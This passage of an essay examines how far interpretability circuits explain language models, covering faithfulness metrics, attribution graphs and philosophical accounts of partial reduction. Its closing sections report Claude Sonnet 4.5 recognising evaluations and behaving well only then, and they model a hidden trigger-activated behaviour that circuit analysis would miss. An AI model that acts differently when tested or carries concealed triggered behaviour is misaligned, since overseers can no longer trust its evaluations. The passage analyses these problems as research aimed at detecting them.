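The backup name movers show how such gaps arise. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They also tried a simpler circuit with no backups and about half as many heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

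These results cover only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP running throughout their main experiments. Switching off any one MLP after the first did little harm, but switching off all of these later MLPs left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore recover 87 per cent of the score with the help of a large amount of unexplained computation in the MLPs.

### The effect of the test on the score

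In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had switched off components in exactly the same way. For the indirect-object circuit, the choice of settings made a large difference to the result.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
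|---|---|
| Switch off single connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100 per cent in one version |
| Use the output from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Switch off components at every token position | lower |
| Take the average over more reference sentences | higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt before averaging | much higher |

The median above 100 per cent is particularly awkward because it comes from switching off individual connections at specific positions, the method that best matches how Wang's group had described the circuit. If they had tested the circuit that way, they might have had less confidence in it or included different connections.

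An example with invented numbers shows why the order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Averaging the scores first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, so faithfulness is 98 per cent, even though it is 75 per cent on the first prompt and 1,000 per cent on the second. Averaging those two percentages instead gives 538 per cent.

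The real data had the same problem. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Faithfulness was also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommended reporting the worst cases too. A percentage can become huge when the full model rates the two names almost equally, so the most extreme outliers are weak evidence against the circuit, but the wide spread in the middle half is stronger evidence.

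Different methods can disagree about which connections matter even in a network whose circuit is already known. The same paper reports tests on tiny transformers that a program had built to follow a given algorithm. One of them outputs, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. If a researcher replaces that information with zeros, the network fails, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces it with the information from the same position in another string, nothing changes, because the two are identical, so the connection seems unnecessary.

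Both answers are correct, but for different tasks, depending on whether the circuit should explain how the model works out the position. The indirect-object task raises a similar question about the mechanism that makes the model produce a name. Zero ablation would tend to include that mechanism in the circuit, while mean ablation treats it as given. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports what replaced the missing components.

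### When several circuits fit equally well

Even if a circuit gets a perfect score, a different circuit might do just as well. Large models have too many possible circuits to check them all, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two layers of three neurons each, and had learned to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

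Researchers took a neural network that computes XOR, deleted parts of it in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then asked what each neuron in those circuits was doing. XOR can be built from simpler operations such as AND and OR in several ways, and the same neuron activity often fits more than one interpretation. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

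Starting from the algorithm did not help. The researchers took just two candidate algorithms, searched the network for places that behaved as the algorithms required, and found 159 matches, with some for each algorithm. All of them passed a strict causal test, in which changing a neuron's value always had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.

The problem grew with network size. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

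Some of these numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that gave the right answers, whether or not it was minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. They considered choosing the smallest circuit, but in their experiments size did not single out one explanation, and it would be odd to reject a very different account because it needs one more neuron. Trimming also cannot solve the problem that a single circuit has many interpretations.

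They acknowledge that toy networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at a larger scale should show why. This seems fair, although the results do not establish that GPT-2 small has thousands of equally good indirect-object circuits. The results do show that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being the only explanation. That may not matter if the aim is just to predict or control the model, provided the rival explanations lead to the same predictions.

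### Changing the prompts

Even a unique and perfectly faithful circuit might apply only to the prompts used to find it. Wang and colleagues made a first test of this by using the circuit to predict the model's errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was only 0.4 per cent. The prediction was correct, though the researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

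They did not test the circuit itself on the new sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using prompts in which Mary's name appeared one to three times before the final blank and John's always appeared twice.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model's score | Original circuit's score | Faithfulness | Expanded circuit's score |
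|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

According to the three-step algorithm, the circuit should have failed on the second and third kinds of prompt, but it did much better than the full model. A test that checked only for correct answers would have counted this as a success, even though the circuit no longer reproduced the model's growing uncertainty.

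The method of testing caused this. On the original prompts, only John's second mention has an important path to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit included only that path. When the researchers switched off everything else, they also cut off any information about Mary's second mention. The circuit could detect that John was repeated but not that Mary was, so the test in effect determined that it would always suppress John. In the full model, several of the same heads responded about equally to both repeated names.

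Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts. Both circuits they found used exactly the same 26 heads as the original. The only additions were connections from the extra mentions of Mary, which raised the total from 110 to 120 for two mentions and 130 for three. These expanded circuits scored 77 and 79 per cent of the full model's score. That is lower than the original circuit scored on its own prompts, but they did not outscore the full model on the changed prompts, as the original circuit had.

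The researchers concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, but this is truer of its heads than of the three-step algorithm used to explain them. The algorithm gives no reason to prefer one repeated name to another, yet the model usually chooses correctly. The researchers traced part of this to a single previous-token head that responds mainly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the expanded circuit did better when that name was Mary. They left the rest for later work. The changed prompts closely resembled the originals, so the reuse of the heads is weak evidence of how the circuit would behave on sentences with a different structure, such as ones with pronouns instead of names.

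### Attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to use in explanations because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that replaces neurons with more interpretable units. The researchers developed it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

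The researchers train a second network to imitate the MLPs of a language model. It has millions of units called features, but only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to produce a certain word next. The language model with this network in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure doesn't mean that the method captures half of the model's ordinary behaviour.

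To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model's mistakes. At each layer and token they calculate what the features have missed and add it back:

MLP output = contributions of active features + error

They also fix the attention patterns to those the original model produced on the prompt. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original, however poor the features are, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. The explanation should be judged by how much of the output depends on the error terms.

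The attribution graph shows how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the errors contribute to the next token. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of this the features account for. The completeness score, which is unrelated to Wang's criterion, is the share of the input to important parts of the graph that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors can enter at every step along a path. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at each of two steps, only 64 per cent of the result can be traced back to the prompt.

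A graph can contain millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential parts. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default setting produced a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The diagrams in the paper are simpler still and show only what the researchers found most interesting. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

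When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the size of the answer, while others determine that its last digit is 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines the two to get 95. When the researchers tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It had kept the rough size but changed the last digit, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they instead suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92, as if both numbers ended in 6. The two pathways seem to be real, but the diagram does not exactly predict the effects of interfering with them.

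More systematic tests gave similar results. The effect of one feature on another in the graph predicted fairly well what happened when the researchers suppressed the first feature in the original model, with a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A graph may therefore be reliable for neighbouring steps but much less so for a long chain.

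The largest omission is attention. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, a graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head moved it. Suppose a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. This explains little, because it leaves out the important step, in which a head found the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". Similarly, when the model chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model recognised the right one.

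The indirect-object analysis has almost the opposite gap, since it explained where the heads attend but left out the MLPs. An attribution graph for the sentence about Mary and John would presumably connect "Mary" in the prompt to "Mary" in the output but miss most of what the S-inhibition heads do.

The features cause other difficulties. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the graph for the model's refusal consisted mostly of errors around the disguised words, so nobody could trace what had triggered it. Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They have to group several features by hand to describe one general tendency.

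In their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate depends on their judgement of what is satisfying and on which prompts they chose. It cannot be combined with the scores for individual graphs to give the percentage of the model they understand. Anthropic also cautioned that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools.

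### A test on a known mechanism

Other researchers checked the method on a behaviour they already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to supply a two-digit number larger than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a team at the interpretability company Goodfire trained its own replacement for the model's MLPs, with 589,824 features, to see whether it would recover the same mechanism. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 59 per cent of the time.

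The team built an attribution graph from the 1711 prompt alone, selected the features that most affected the most likely answers, and tested them on about 100 other starting years. Many were clearly relevant, and on ordinary text some activated just before the larger numbers in a sequence. But their effects differed from those of Hanna's neurons. The feature that most strongly promoted the answer 18 favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years from 1706 to 1714.

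This partly confirms the method, because it found relevant features without guidance about where to look, but it did not reproduce the known mechanism. Goodfire was unsure why the features' effects seemed less sensible than the text that activated them, and suggested that measuring one feature at a time might miss what several do together. The narrow feature is easier to explain, because a graph built from a single prompt will pick out features that suit that prompt, and other features may do the same job for later years.

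### Coarse and fine circuits

The choice of units also affects whether a circuit applies to a whole task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. It examined whether different examples of a task lead to the same circuit, and whether unrelated tasks lead to different ones.

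Neither kind of circuit met both requirements. The circuits of large components were consistent within each task, but those for unrelated tasks contained mostly the same MLP blocks. Such a circuit may well be necessary for a task but reveal little about how the model does it. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied too much to describe any task in general. Using smaller units can therefore make an explanation more precise but narrow the range of inputs it covers.

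Two circuits can share few parts and still work in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when the inputs vary, the usual methods can find structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. It also notes that a token's frequency in the training text can affect how a model behaves, even on tasks where the tokens have no meaning. If different circuits often carry out the same computation, comparing lists of components will make explanations look narrower than they are. Such a comparison can also overstate an explanation's reach, as with the indirect-object circuit, where all 26 heads carried over to the new prompts but the three-step algorithm could no longer explain the model's choice.

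## Where circuits resemble partial reductions and where they differ

Schaffner developed his account of partial explanations for biology, and nobody seems to have applied it by name to circuits in neural networks, so this comparison is not an established reading of his work. It is natural to try because a circuit diagram looks much like the diagrams in the articles he analysed, with a few parts, arrows between them and one behaviour they are supposed to cause.

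### One circuit under Schaffner's tests

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, features for "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital, and both groups promoted "Austin". The researchers then changed some of these features in the original model.

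| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | the Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | the "say a capital" features weaken, and the Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | the model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | the model answers "Sacramento" |

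In Schaffner's terms, the field elements (FE) include the design of transformers, the replacement of neurons with features, earlier evidence that models can reason in several steps, and the two rival explanations. The preferred causal model system (PCMS) is the simplified diagram, which one can write as a single long statement: Dallas features activate Texas features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and so on. In the worm research, the preferred model displaced its rivals, but here the researchers kept both explanations because they concluded that the language model reasons in two steps and also takes a shortcut.

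The explanation has the ingredients Schaffner wanted in a partly reductive one, but its identities are uncertain. The critical identity is that a group of features stands for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features from the passages of text that activate them, and they call the short labels very rough. The swap with California is better evidence, since it changed the answer exactly as expected if the label is right. Some other swaps, in which the inserted place was not an American state, required the researchers to insert the new features more strongly. So the features may stand for something narrower than a territory with a capital.

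Schaffner also required both sides of a reduction to be codified enough to judge whether it succeeds. The network's side is fully explicit, but the higher-level claim is less so because it combines two routes to the answer, one through Texas and a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin. If suppressing the Texas features had left the answer unchanged, a defender could have said that the shortcut produced it. To rule out that reply, researchers would have to say beforehand how much each route contributes. The California swap largely avoids the problem, because the shortcut can't produce "Sacramento".

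The claim is weakest at stating its exceptions. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and add that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but can't guarantee them. This is candid, but it doesn't let anyone tell in advance which prompts are exceptions. In optics, anyone can measure a slit before doing the calculation to see whether it is an exception. A comparable statement about the model might be that it takes the two-step route for every American city with more than 100,000 inhabitants, except state capitals. Researchers could check that city by city, and it might well turn out to be false.

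### Prompt templates and laboratory agar

A prompt template limits the scope of a circuit much as agar and a lawn of bacteria limit the explanation of social feeding in worms. Both setups make results repeatable by holding most things fixed, but the explanation then tends to omit whatever was fixed. For example, the 2002 model of the worms left out the lawn's effect on oxygen, and the indirect-object circuit leaves out why the language model produces a name at all.

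The template is the more exact limit, because one can list every sentence it allows. Suppose a researcher has 15 sentence patterns, 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects. With two different names in each sentence, that makes

15 × 100 × 99 × 20 × 20 = 59.4 million prompts

There are many prompts, but they share only 15 patterns, so even testing all of them would reveal little about a sixteenth pattern. A biologist, by contrast, can't list everything that is constant in a dish, and may learn only later that one of those things mattered.

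*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives two examples of results that failed or weakened when the texts or the task changed. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern, but in another set of texts the neuron responded most to different kinds of sentences. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the team changed the format of the task slightly, those components performed worse. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that other parts of the model must also be involved.

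The comparison is less close outside the laboratory. Wild worms live in soil, which biologists can sample. A language model's closest equivalent to the wild is the text people send it. That text changes as people find new uses for the model, and some people write prompts to make it misbehave. A circuit could hold for nearly all ordinary text and still fail on the prompts that matter most.

### A known lowest level and a missing theory above it

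The largest difference from biology is that researchers already know everything about a network's lowest level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Researchers know every weight (a number set by training) and can compute the output for any input, yet they have to study the network by experiment. A physicist would be in a similar position if she knew all the particles and forces perfectly and could move each atom at will.

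A tiny network makes the point. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The output y is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if both inputs are 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 0. These lines are the complete reducing theory, T1, and every output follows from them by arithmetic. A reader can also see that the network works because h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 cancels the count when both are on. In a network with billions of weights, every output still follows by arithmetic, but nobody can see why the network works by looking at the arithmetic.

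For a neural network, unusually, Nagel's connectability requirement is therefore harder to meet than his derivability requirement. Running the network derives its output on a given prompt, and no one could do the equivalent for a bacterium in 1961. But the derivation doesn't contain terms such as "Texas" or "indirect object", which still have to be connected to the network's computation. The derivation also falls short of the general laws Nagel wanted, because each run yields the output for only one prompt, and even a million runs don't establish the output for the next.

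Circuit research often lacks T2, the higher-level theory that a circuit would explain. Classical genetics was a working theory for decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA, so a molecular account of dominance could be checked against an independent theory. With many circuits, researchers write the higher-level description while they are looking for the components, and can adjust either to fit the other. Jacob and Monod were in a similar position with the operon, so circuits differ in this way from classical genetics but not from all of biology.

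Studies of behaviour could supply some of what is missing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise treating behavioural research as a rival to research on mechanisms. They point out that in other sciences the search for a mechanism usually begins with a careful description of the phenomenon. For language models, researchers would not only score answers as right or wrong but also document odd cases, look for patterns in how a model fails, and test for signs that distinguish one algorithm from another.

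*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a higher-level claim that was made before any circuit was found. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to an earlier step. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue reasonably well. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but did not start at the right points. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. A later circuit analysis would therefore have a definite claim to explain, one that the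 researchers had not shaped to fit the circuit's components.

Interventions are another difference, and mostly an advantage. A biologist who kills a worm's neuron with a laser cannot restore it and try something else on the same animal, whereas a researcher can undo any change to a network and rerun the same prompt. (People outside the company that owns a commercial model usually can't do this at all.)

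Precise interventions can still be hard to interpret. The DeepMind team complains that self-repair, in which other components compensate for a missing one, prevents causal experiments from giving clean information. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, a state the model may never enter on its own. Their technique also guarantees that some internal effects will agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

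### Whether a network has one correct description

Philosophical writers on interpretability disagree about what makes a higher-level description good. Williams and colleagues deny that each network has a single true decomposition. Their example is feature splitting, in which the same method divides a model's activity into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. This is a defect only if one division must be the right one. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a simple step in one mechanism and the product of another, in which channels open and close, and neither level is more real. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and they accept that different aims may need different decompositions. For the same reason, they think researchers can dismiss Hendrycks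 and Hiscott's charge of reductionism.

Schaffner would probably have liked much of this, since his own explanations mix levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, think a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation, and argue that there is only one. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. Researchers know nearly everything about a network's implementation and want to find its goal and algorithm.

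On this view, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations at successive layers, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the values the explanation predicts for them, then the explanation is faithful on a given input distribution to the extent that each s is close to the corresponding x. An explanation that matches the network's output by producing the right name, but through the wrong intermediate steps, would fail. This definition improves on comparing outputs, but it presupposes a translation between a step such as "discard the repeated name" and a list of numbers. Schaffner's reduction functions were supposed to provide that kind of translation, and most of his difficulties in genetics came from them.

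Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report a case that is awkward for both views. Two teams analysed how networks perform the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both seemed valid for the same model. If there is only one ur-explanation, at least one team was wrong, even though its evidence looked good. Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflict either, because two incompatible accounts of one algorithm can't both be true, even though a cell and a molecule can both belong to true explanations.

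To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of virtues taken from the philosophy of science. One is that a good explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. Both terms can be measured in bits. Suppose an explanation has a log accuracy of −40 and a complexity of 30, so its score is −70. Adding an exception costs 15 bits. If that raises the log accuracy to −32, the score falls to −77, and the exception isn't worth having. If it raises the log accuracy to −20, the score improves to −65, and the explanation should include it.

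We can judge the exceptions that Schaffner allowed in a partial reduction by how much complexity they add to the explanation. "Except at narrow slits" is short and covers many failures, so it adds little. A long list of unrelated prompts on which a circuit fails would add a great deal. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field needs a clearer definition of simplicity. They also find that current methods neglect unification, the ability of one explanation to connect many different observations, which is the main thing a collection of fragments lacks.

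### Full understanding or useful fragments

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the enterprise depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, is willing to bet on something similar. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal opinion piece, he argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. One of his reasons is that outward behaviour may not reveal whether a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Another is that future systems will probably look very different, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

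Gao also thinks progress is measurable. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so there is plenty of room to improve. His main evidence is OpenAI's research on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train new models to have simpler circuits. The indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team's test is also somewhat stricter, because it replaces the rest of the model with values averaged over all the pretraining text, not just over prompts for the task.

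However, these are new models, built to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that his team could extend the technique to existing models. Biologists who study a convenient strain of worm also have to ask whether their findings generalize, but they did not design the worm to have simple explanations. Until someone finds the same small circuits in an ordinary model, the circuits are evidence of how a network could perform a task more than of how most networks do.

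Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely too, but gave up that goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into features. They reduced the technique's approximation error but could not say what a given error meant for understanding the model. Their later successes came from what they call "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". They suspect that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. Researchers have understood some of the structure and very little of the tail. The team thinks work on complete reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several. They want researchers to prove their understanding on a practical task, for example by predicting which change to a prompt will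 stop an unwanted behaviour.

Nanda's team takes its leading example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as acting against its instructions or users' interests, the rate had dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The pattern may also have contained something that directly caused bad behaviour. Nanda's team considers this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

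This is a fragment in Schaffner's sense. It is valuable, although it explains very little about how the model recognises a test. Its purpose also differs from that of his examples. De Bono and Bargmann wanted to know why worms clump, whereas Anthropic mainly wanted its test to work again.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers should start from small components, and recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons instead. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A large model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can grasp perhaps a kilobyte of explanation. They argue that if such a short explanation were adequate, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. Finally, they say that fifteen years of interpretability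 research have produced almost no practical benefits.

The point about rare cases is serious. The argument from size is weaker, because it applies to explaining everything a model does, not to explaining one behaviour. Mendel's ratio is far shorter than a description of the molecules in a pea plant, but the plant still depends on those molecules. The advice to begin at a higher level is also less of an alternative to mechanistic explanation than it sounds, because Williams and colleagues count mechanisms at any level as mechanisms. The pattern that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The Sonnet 4.5 case counts against their claim about returns but supports their preference for simple, high-level methods.

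Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will crowd out science. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had tried. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later blog post, argues more specifically that if researchers compare every study of a model's internals with methods that use fewer resources and don't examine the internals, only studies that improve a score will survive, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score. This seems too strict, since a correct prediction about a new prompt is evidence of understanding as well as a practical result. But the Sonnet case illustrates the risk, because the intervention succeeded without much explanation of why.

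### What a fragment can show about the rest of a model

A circuit can be good evidence that a mechanism is present. The California swap, for example, is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses something like an intermediate step on the Dallas prompt. But safety researchers often need to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users or sabotaging its work, and a circuit is much weaker evidence for that.

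Suppose that a model's output on a prompt x is

M(x) = g(x) + t(x)·d(x)

where g is its normal behaviour, d is something dangerous, and t is 1 if the prompt contains a certain trigger and 0 otherwise. If none of the test prompts contains the trigger, t is always 0, and a circuit consisting of g alone matches the model perfectly. The usual requirement that every part of a circuit should matter would even exclude d, because removing it changes nothing on those prompts. The circuit is a correct explanation of the behaviour it was meant to explain, and it leaves out the only part that a safety researcher needed to know about.

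More testing helps only up to a point. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of missing it in n independent prompts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With 100,000 prompts and p equal to 3 in 100,000, this is about 5 per cent. A researcher who sees no failure can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 in 100,000. But if the model answers 100 million prompts a day, the behaviour could still occur almost 3,000 times daily. The calculation applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the sample, so it gives no protection against someone who knows the trigger.

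Complete understanding is appealing partly because it would solve the problem in principle. A commenter on Gao's essay replied that even one perfectly reliable answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer, and thought this was unattainable. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of the possible inputs but none for all of them together. Schaffner's patches in biology raise the same possibility. If it holds for neural networks, researchers could still explain every region separately, but they would need a way to know they had not missed one.

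Fragments can support a claim of absence if researchers add a premise about what a dangerous mechanism would need. A model that behaves well only during tests has to distinguish tests from ordinary use. If it always does so through the pattern that Lindsey's team found, then removing that pattern exposes the hidden behaviour on every prompt, including those nobody has tried. This argument depends on the model having no other way to recognise tests. Researchers found the eight backup heads in the indirect-object circuit only after switching off the main ones, and a model could likewise have a second way of recognising tests that nobody has yet had reason to look for.
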